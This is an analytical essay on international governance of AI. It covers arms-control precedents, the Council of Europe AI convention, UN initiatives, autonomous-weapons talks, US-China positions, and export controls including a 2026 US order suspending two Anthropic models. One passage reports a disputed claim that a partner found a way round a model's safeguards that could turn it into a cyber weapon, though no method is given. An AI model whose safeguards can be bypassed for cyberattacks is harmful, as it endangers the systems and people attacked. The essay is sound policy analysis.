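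Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the great powers have never clearly held back work on an important weapon unless it had a "ready substitute", meaning another weapon that could do its job. If AI is as useful to armies as many governments expect, it will have no substitute, so limits on it would have no precedent.

They explain away the obvious exceptions. States could renounce biological weapons because nuclear weapons deterred enemies better and germs might harm the side that used them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing them, and hardly anyone at the time thought they would be useful there. The ABM Treaty restricted defences that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States left the treaty once such defences began to look workable.

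Great powers have accepted invasive checks on important weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues also list arms control treaties since 1868, but they go too far in concluding that none is a precedent for verified limits on the major powers. Their own list includes inspections under the INF Treaty and an "intrusive verification regime" for chemical weapons. For New START, they mention only monitoring by each side's own technical means, such as satellites, although American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for years.

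The narrower claim about substitutes fits these cases better. Missiles on submarines and aircraft could serve many of the same purposes as those the INF Treaty abolished, and modern armies had little need for poison gas. New START left each side with more than enough warheads to destroy the other. Nuclear test bans fit the claim less clearly, because they restrict development. But the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere still allowed underground tests, and by the time states negotiated a complete ban in 1996, the leading powers could rely partly on old test data and computers. The complete ban has never entered into force.

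The best counterexample is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. Most admirals at the time considered them the decisive weapon at sea, and aircraft had not yet shown that they could replace them in war. The treaty also limited aircraft carriers, so it did not simply move the great powers on to the next weapon. It restricted the technology as well as the numbers, capping battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 16 inches. Emery-Xu and colleagues include the treaty in their list but do not discuss it.

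They could reply that the members kept large fleets, went on improving them and could spend the savings on cruisers. That is true, and it suggests a distinction between giving up a technology and capping it. There is no good historical case of great powers abandoning a decisive weapon without a replacement, but they have capped such a weapon at least once, for fourteen years, at levels that left the strongest members secure. A ceiling on the most advanced AI would be closer to that cap than to a ban.

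The idea of a "ready substitute" is also vague enough that a critic can find one behind almost any treaty afterwards, because a government that gives up a weapon nearly always believes it can manage without it. Great powers have also negotiated seriously about only a few major technologies, too few to show what they will never do. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that AI might lead to unprecedented political structures.

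### Did the Cold War manage without law?

The Soviet Union and the United States had very different ideas of law and little faith in each other's promises, yet they reached agreements that held for years. This seems to show that an AI treaty does not need a healthy legal order to support it.

The history of SALT II, a second treaty on long-range missiles, supports this view. The two countries signed it in 1979, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan and the US Senate never approved the treaty. Both governments still broadly kept to its limits until 1986, when President Reagan abandoned them. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through parallel announcements, with no treaty and no inspections. Fear, cost and satellite monitoring evidently explain much of this restraint.

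But the rivals also relied heavily on legal methods. They agreed on exact definitions, because a limit on "launchers" is useless if the parties disagree about what a launcher is. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide forces from them, and set up a commission where officials could raise suspicions in private. When the United States complained that a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty, the Soviet government denied it for years, then admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to demolish the radar.

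Law also restrained the United States through its own Congress. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed it to test space-based defences. Senators objected that this was not the treaty they had approved, and Congress refused to fund tests that the older reading prohibited. This is unusually good evidence that a legal rule affected an important weapons programme, and the rule's effect depended on Congress being willing to defy the president.

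The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme despite a legal promise not to, which nobody could check. The Cold War record also looks better than it was because people remember the agreements that succeeded more readily than the proposals that failed, such as the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. It also took the Cuban missile crisis and more than two decades of building weapons before the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles.

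The Cold War therefore shows that rivals can make arms control work without general respect for international law, but it gives much less reason to think they can do so without precise texts, agreed procedures for complaints, and some people at home who insist on compliance.

### Where AI differs

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ordered the battleships and missiles. The chemical weapons and ozone treaties also reach private firms, through national laws and, for chemicals, international inspectors. But most chemical companies had many other products, and the makers of ozone-destroying gases could sell replacements. A limit on frontier AI would restrict some developers' main business. Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments would accept checks on companies more readily than on their own military projects, though they expect states to become more involved in AI over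 time.

AI also changes faster than treaties do. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that, every six months, better methods halve the computing power needed to train an image-recognition model of a given quality. After three years at that rate, a developer could use one sixty-fourth of the original computing power to reach a level of ability that a treaty had banned. A limit defined by computing power would therefore need frequent revision, perhaps through a voting rule like the Montreal Protocol's. A ten-year pause like the one in 1922 would be hard to define. Six months' notice of withdrawal, as in the landmine ban, might give other members too little time to respond. Leicht adds that governments may change their minds about what AI is for while still negotiating.

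The main weakness of the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation is that AI models are easy to copy. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to make, and a given quantity can only be in one place. Anyone who obtains a trained AI model's files can duplicate them almost for free, and a developer that publishes them cannot take them back. Advanced chips are more like uranium because few companies can make them, but they have far more civilian uses. The Iran nuclear deal is even less useful as a model for binding the leading AI powers, because it limited one country that six stronger ones could pressure together. No group of states can put that kind of pressure on both the United States and China.

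Nuclear limits also depended on diminishing returns. Once each superpower could survive an attack and still destroy the other, extra warheads added little, so each could give some up without losing much security. Nobody knows if the military benefits of AI will level off in this way. If each advance keeps bringing a large military advantage, states will still give up a lot by accepting limits.

Leicht argues that checking compliance with AI limits could mean giving outsiders access to confidential models and training methods, which both Washington and Beijing guard closely. New START partly solved a similar problem with warhead designs by letting the host country cover its warheads before inspectors counted them. An inspector in a data centre would have to establish what the chips were computing as well as how many there were. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that cryptography might allow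 this without revealing the model, but each side would also have to trust that its rival had not tampered with the equipment.

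## What international rules on AI exist, and how do the major powers treat them?

The first treaty written specifically for AI was still not in force in early December 2026. Older human rights law already applies to AI, but it binds companies only indirectly and sets no limit on how powerful AI may become. Most other international agreements on AI are non-binding, and the United States and China have sometimes refused to sign even those.

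### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, which includes the Strasbourg court, has 46 members and is separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI systems consistent with that party's existing human rights duties (Council of Europe, 2024). It lists principles such as privacy, equality, transparency and accountability, and lets each government choose how to carry them out.

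The duties on remedies are more precise. A government that uses AI to decide who receives a disability benefit, for example, must document the system, give rejected applicants enough information to contest the decision, and provide an authority that can hear their complaints. It must also assess the system's risks and, where appropriate, test it before first use. The convention doesn't ban any uses of AI, but it requires governments to consider whether some need a ban.

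Each party must set up an independent body at home to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties that disagree about what the convention requires must seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. The convention has no court or inspectors of its own. A party can leave on three to four months' notice. Amendments take effect only when every party has accepted them, which would make the convention much slower to update than the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

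### Companies, security services and laboratories

The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's duties or by taking "other appropriate measures". The government declares its choice when it joins and can change it at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three such declarations. Norway will apply the duties to companies, the EU will do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures without specifying them.

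The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly called on member states to apply the convention fully to companies and proposed narrowing the exemption for national security, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) objects that the unclear rule on companies makes the law less predictable, which matters because companies develop and deploy so much of the technology. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* attributes the treatment of public and private users to the setting in which the treaty was negotiated. The drafters included non-European governments, and the United States reportedly wanted companies left out altogether, so a stricter rule might have meant fewer signatures.

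A government does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. Opinio Juris calls the security clause a "blanket exemption", which is slightly too strong, because a security service that used AI to follow dissidents arbitrarily would still violate the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But the dissidents could not rely on the convention's rules on documentation and complaints, and without those rules they might never learn of the surveillance.

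Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore spend months training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, before most of the convention's duties applied to it. Under the convention, governments should still exchange information about risks that emerge in research. The convention does little to restrain a race between AI powers, and its drafters did not design it to.

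### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

Albania became the convention's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The others include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and Ukraine. France, Germany and Italy have not signed individually and are covered only by the EU's signature, although a Council of Europe leaflet counts "all G7 members" among the signatories. China and Russia have not signed. A country that took no part in the drafting, such as China, can join only by invitation, once the convention is in force and all its parties consent.

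The European Parliament gave its consent to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and as of 23 October it was still the only signatory to have done so.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so it counts towards the five but not the three. Once these conditions are met, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more governments had ratified it the day after the October count, it could not have taken effect before February 2027. Since the EU's members have left the matter to the EU, the three Council of Europe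 members will probably have to be countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Britain and Ukraine.

Slow ratification is common and does not prove that governments have lost interest. The two 1966 human rights covenants took ten years to enter into force. But AI could change a great deal in much less time, and five ratifications is a low threshold.

### What older human rights law covers

Human rights treaties rarely mention particular technologies. A government's duty not to discriminate is the same whether an official or a computer makes the decision. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution, drafted by the United States, affirming that governments must protect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems.

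Courts have already applied older law in this way. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined official records to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. The court held that the system violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because outsiders could not check how it worked. The government accepted the ruling.

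In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the privacy and freedom of expression of a man who had carried a cardboard figure of a jailed activist on the Moscow metro. The police appear to have used facial recognition to identify him from images online and then to find him in the metro. Russia had already left the Council of Europe and does not carry out the court's judgments. In both cases existing law was clear enough to apply to the technology, but the results differed because only one government accepted the court's authority.

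The larger gaps concern risks that have not yet caused harm and the duties of companies. Human rights treaties require states to protect people from abuse by companies, but they do not usually bind the companies themselves. The UN's 2011 guiding principles on business and human rights set out a responsibility for companies to respect rights, but create no legal duty. It is also unclear what a government owes people abroad when a company on its territory releases a harmful AI model.

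A disaster caused by a future AI system would affect the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, holds that governments must protect people from foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change. A lawyer could make a similar argument about dangerous AI. However, the court could draw on decades of agreed climate science and on Switzerland's own emissions targets, and superintelligence has no close equivalent of either. Even a successful case would bind only one government, and rival countries could continue developing the technology.

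### The United Nations: evidence, discussion and a deadline

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess and report on research, somewhat as the UN's climate panel does. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Assembly scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, and the Assembly limited both to non-military uses of AI.

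The panel would be useful to negotiators even without legal powers, because governments cannot agree on a limit if they disagree about what AI can do. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

On 23 November 2026 António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. Speaking at the end of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

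The summit's host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But the summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips. Many of the governments asking for safety rules have few chips and no leading AI company, so they want access to the technology as much as restraint from those who control it.

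The next day, at a Security Council debate on conflict resolution and rapid technological change, Guterres called for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of checking risks, and accountability for the companies that build it (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He also said that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told the same debate that no weapon or technology should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

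Guterres asked for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons but only a "multilateral framework" for AI risks in general, which can be non-binding. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. The Security Council could in principle impose binding duties on every state, but the United States and China can each veto this.

### The Paris Call

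On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, and four research and civil society organisations. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though others can still join.

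Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) says the risks of frontier models are "inherently global" and that no state or company can manage them alone. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

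That criticism is fair, but the form has one advantage over a treaty, which is that companies can make commitments directly. They cannot normally become parties to a treaty, and they control most of the information governments need about AI incidents. Several made a promise in the Paris Call, although none of the six governments has authority over the American headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

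### Talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can identify, select and attack targets without a person intervening. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and has 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

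At the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to such negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons.

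The conference instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after it is drafted. Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement under way by the end of 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

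Russia is right that the laws of war already apply. Armies may not deliberately attack civilians, whatever weapon they use, and a commander who deploys an autonomous drone must still distinguish soldiers from civilians. The dispute is over whether those rules are enough when nobody chooses the individual target. Whether an attack would harm too many civilians depends on circumstances that may change after launch. It may also be unclear who is responsible if the software makes a mistake that no commander intended or could have predicted.

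The new mandate goes beyond general discussion by giving governments a text to work on. But a government that dislikes binding rules can take part for two years and then use the consensus rule to keep the result voluntary. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did with the landmine ban, but this would leave out the countries that make many of the weapons.

### What the major powers want

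The United States has moved furthest from its earlier position. Under President Biden it promoted the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe convention. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticizes many international efforts for promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or for giving Chinese companies influence over standards. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

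The Trump administration opposed international control over AI, but it was evidently willing to talk about using AI to monitor a treaty. That same week, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI system for verification.

China presents itself as the defender of the UN's role. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 emphasises sovereignty, equal rights to develop AI and a larger voice for developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and China published an action plan covering research, infrastructure, technical standards and safety. The plan calls for governments to assess risks together, but it includes no inspections and no cap on development. This fits Ginsburg's finding that authoritarian governments often build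 international institutions while avoiding rulings by outsiders. China's approach also appeals to countries that mainly want affordable technology, whatever they think of its political system.

The EU is the only one of these powers to have ratified an AI treaty, and its own law already required most of what the treaty requires. In its proposal to join the convention, the European Commission (2025) planned to meet the duties on companies through the AI Act and other EU law. The Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Like the convention, it leaves out military uses and national security. Governments without a law like the AI Act would have to change more to comply with the convention.

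The Global South has no single position. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy treats AI largely as a means of development, and the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called in 2025 for the UN to play the central role in governing AI. Many developing countries want much stricter rules on weapons. In the 2023 Belén Communiqué, more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. But India, which has a large army and hostile neighbours, voted against a General Assembly resolution on those weapons later that year. Military interests seem to explain this split better than wealth or respect for law.

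### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The talks produced no joint statement. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

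The Lima pledge requires little of either government, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It defines no terms, has no means of verification, and does not cover AI systems that advise a president or interpret warnings of an attack. It is still a useful shared starting point. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen in November 2026 is a natural place to make it more precise, for example by agreeing on which parts of a warning system must have a person in charge.

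Nuclear launch is also unusually easy for the two countries to agree on, because a mistake by either could destroy both. A limit on training frontier models is harder to accept, since each may see the other's restraint as an opportunity.

### Weak law or a young technology?

Governments often start with non-binding texts when they do not understand a technology well. A declaration is much easier to revise than a treaty. The General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on outer space in 1963 and a treaty followed in 1967, ten years after the first satellite. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first atomic bomb. ChatGPT, which made the current kind of AI widely known, appeared only in late 2022. On this view, the Paris Call and the UN panel may be early steps towards binding rules.

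Urgent practical problems can produce treaties sooner. Governments agreed on a radio convention in 1906, about a decade after Guglielmo Marconi's first experiments, because stations needed to exchange messages without interfering with each other. AI might create a comparable need for a common way to report dangerous incidents.

Governments have also made binding domestic law on AI even though the technology is new. The EU has its AI Act, China has regulated public generative AI services since 2023, and California passed a law on frontier developers in 2025. If officials know enough about AI to regulate companies, uncertainty cannot be their only reason for refusing to accept binding international rules. They may want to be able to change course without asking another country, a preference that predates any recent decline of international law.

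The United States and China have each endorsed some non-binding texts on AI and declined to endorse others. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the statement of an AI summit in Paris, which China and about sixty others supported. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments at a meeting in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not. That same month both endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that called for secure and trustworthy AI and emphasised voluntary cooperation and access to the technology.

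| Text | Legally binding? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, once in force | Signed, not ratified | Not signed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | Refused | Signed |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI, February 2026 | No | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Not signed | Not signed |

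The two governments evidently care about the content of these texts as well as their legal form. Both accepted a broad statement that left them free to develop AI as they wished, but avoided one on how their armed forces should use it. Weaker respect for law could make them less willing to sign treaties, but it cannot explain why they turn down texts that are not legally binding.

Of all the gaps in AI law, the lack of a treaty on autonomous weapons is the hardest to explain by the technology's newness. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and they know roughly what a treaty would say. In 1995 the parties to that convention banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army was known to have used them widely. But blinding lasers had ready substitutes, whereas many armies expect autonomous weapons to be decisive.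 The main obstacle to a treaty is that some of the strongest military powers do not want one. Some of the strongest powers also did not want the 1997 treaty banning landmines, at a time when few people thought international law was collapsing.

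## Where is AI governed by power, and who loses protection?

Governments already decide which chips and AI models people in other countries can use, without a treaty on the subject. The United States uses export controls, China uses its own export controls and the technology it sells abroad, and the European Union makes foreign companies follow its rules if they want European customers. Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, argues that such measures are replacing common rules with "techno-blocs", in which some governments and leading AI companies trade chips, energy and market access and shut others out.

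Few of these measures break international law, because a state may generally choose what it exports. The countries affected therefore suffer more from the lack of any rule that protects them than from lawbreaking.

### How chips become leverage

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Weymouth puts Nvidia's share of the market for data centre chips at 92 per cent. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 65 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking and depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The United States claims legal authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so its Commerce Department can require a licence even for a sale between two foreign companies. It can refuse the licence or attach conditions, and a buyer who rejects the conditions will struggle to find equally good chips elsewhere.

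The Biden administration used this leverage against China from October 2022 and persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries, including Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, faced caps. The United States imposed the tiers on other countries, but it published them, so a government could look up its own position.

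In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It made separate deals instead. The United Arab Emirates, which the rule had put in a restrictive tier, got access to leading Nvidia chips by accepting American security standards and offering money and cheap energy. American companies and a Saudi-backed firm announced $80 billion of joint projects, including $20 billion for data centres in the United States. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell one of its stronger chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

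These deals resemble the tribute in Goddard and Newman's account of neo-royalism. They also favour countries with something to offer. The Gulf states could escape a restrictive tier because they have capital and energy, while a poor country with neither may have been better off under the published caps.

### Switching off a model

A government has more control over a model that people use through the internet, because the developer can cut off access at any moment. On 12 June 2026, at 5.21 pm, the US Commerce Department sent the American developer Anthropic a letter about its two newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to bar every foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could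 not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were offline by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

The letter used a procedure that lets the department privately tell a company it now needs an export licence. Officials had often used this procedure to stop chip sales to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the letter was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

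The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter applied to all foreigners, but the provision it cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it, since the user receives answers but never obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on large numbers of those answers.

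The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders had little evidence to judge who was right. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

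The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). A June executive order had promised a "voluntary" framework for reviewing frontier models. In mid-October the administration had still not published it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

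### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers running restricted models on computers overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the kind of access the American letter had cut off. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

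Although the list is still a draft, companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. A country that turned to Chinese suppliers after the events of June would therefore depend on the Chinese government's discretion instead of another government's, though China has at least published its draft.

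### What an affected country can do

Belonging to an American techno-bloc evidently gave allies little protection from the June order. Britain asked for an exemption. Few countries are closer to the United States, and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A source close to Trump put the chance of an exemption at zero, according to Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026). The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

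Legal remedies are not much better. A company sued in Washington on 23 June, but American export law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging a government agency. At the World Trade Organization, a government can defend export controls by invoking national security. China complained there about the American chip controls in December 2022, and years later no panel had ruled on the complaint. Even a country that won might gain little, since a retaliatory tariff on American goods would not restore access to a model.

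The International Court of Justice said in Nicaragua's case against the United States that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or some other specific duty requires it. The court found the American trade embargo unlawful because it violated the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce. A government that wants legal protection against losing access to AI models would need a similar promise before a dispute began.

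Otherwise its protection depends on the form in which it obtains the technology.

| What a country relies on | Who can cut it off | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Imported chips | The United States and other governments that control chipmaking | Chips already installed, until they wear out or fall behind |
| A foreign model used through the internet | The developer or its home government | Nothing |
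| A published model run on local computers | Nobody, once someone has downloaded it | The downloaded copy, but not later versions |

Published models offer the most independence because anyone with a copy can keep using it. A hospital in Nairobi can do so whatever happens in Washington or Beijing. Security officials worry about these models because criminals can keep using their copies too.

### Companies with public powers

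In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2026) thinks the most important divide in AI may be between governments and companies, rather than between East and West or rich and poor countries. By 2022 companies were releasing nearly all the significant new models, although universities had done much of the early research with public money. Chesterman compares the largest technology companies with the East India Company, which once had its own army. The technology companies have no armies, but their political and cultural influence is arguably wider. Their users want safer products but have no leverage over the companies, which have no interest in limiting themselves at the expense of profit.

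Weymouth similarly calls the leading firms "digital warlords", because they set the terms on which others may use AI and governments cannot fully control them. This seems to exaggerate the firms' independence from their home governments, since Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June order but still withdrew its best models the same evening. The description fits the firms' relations with foreign governments better, since Britain had no control over either Anthropic or the Commerce Department.

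Chesterman considers breaking companies up or nationalising them, two old remedies for excessive private power. Britain effectively nationalised the East India Company in 1858. Either remedy might help the citizens of the country that uses it, but nationalisation would do nothing for people elsewhere, who would then depend directly on a foreign government.

### Three regulatory models and human rights

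In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Risse argues that regulation protects rights only where a government can enforce rules on the main AI developers, has leading AI technology under its jurisdiction, and is committed to rights even when they are inconvenient. China meets the first two conditions, but the Communist Party's idea of national security overrides its data protection laws. The United States has the technology but has done little to regulate it. The European Union has the strongest commitment to rights but builds few of the leading models. Risse adds that even the EU's AI Act allows worrying uses in policing and migration.

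Risse's description of the United States doesn't fully fit the events of June 2026, when the government showed it could enforce a rule on a leading developer, at least for a few weeks. It used that power for national security, while the country still had no general federal privacy law. The lack of protection for rights therefore looks more like a political choice than an inability to govern AI.

China has never ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, the United States has never ratified the one on economic and social rights, and the EU is a party to neither. Risse therefore also overstates their commitments when he writes that all three powers have ratified the human rights framework.

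### The case for acting without a treaty

Governments with leverage can act quickly. The Commerce Department withdrew two models in an evening, while the Council of Europe convention was still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. These governments also need few partners, because a handful of countries control the most advanced chipmaking. If Sacks was right about Fable, people around the world were safer while it was offline, even though nobody had consulted them, and waiting for a treaty would have left them exposed.

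Such controls can also develop into shared rules. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology began coordinating their export rules through an informal group, which has supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty ever since. The Emirati promise to follow American security standards could begin a similar process for AI chips.

The argument depends heavily on the government being right about the danger, which secrecy makes hard to check. A government can use an unpublished standard to punish a company it dislikes as well as to stop a dangerous model. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that the administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic.

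Protection also goes mainly to the powerful. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earths, which many manufacturers need. Within weeks the United States suspended a new export rule aimed at subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China suspended its rare earth controls in return. China got relief because it could hurt American industry. Eight months later Britain asked for relief without making threats and did not get it.

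The exchange over rare earths also shows how one control leads to another. Even friendly countries have reason to reduce their dependence on the United States. France is supporting its own developer, Mistral, and building data centres partly with Emirati money. Germany plans to run OpenAI's technology for public services in a German company's cloud, which protects the data but leaves the country reliant on an American model. If enough customers find alternatives, the United States will have less leverage in a real emergency.

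### Would a safety pact leave repression alone?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to a pact limited to catastrophic risks, and both kept to it. Each would keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, prevent its companies' models from helping anyone make biological weapons, hold back the most powerful new models until they passed safety tests, and warn the other about serious incidents.

A pact limiting the most powerful AI models would probably make no noticeable difference to a Uyghur in Xinjiang. Risse describes police systems there that combine facial recognition, DNA records and compulsory phone software, and produce risk scores that can lead to detention. China built these systems years before the current frontier models existed, so the limit would not affect them. Nor would it affect the facial recognition that Huawei has supplied to the police in Islamabad, or the AI tools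 that American agencies use to track immigrants. The pact might delay some future form of surveillance, but governments can already do a great deal of surveillance with older models.

Such a pact could therefore leave repression untouched. That is a weak reason to reject it, because the same repression would continue without the pact, along with the danger of catastrophe. People in countries with no say in the negotiations would benefit if the pact prevented an engineered pandemic. Existing human rights duties would also remain, since two governments cannot cancel what they owe to other states.

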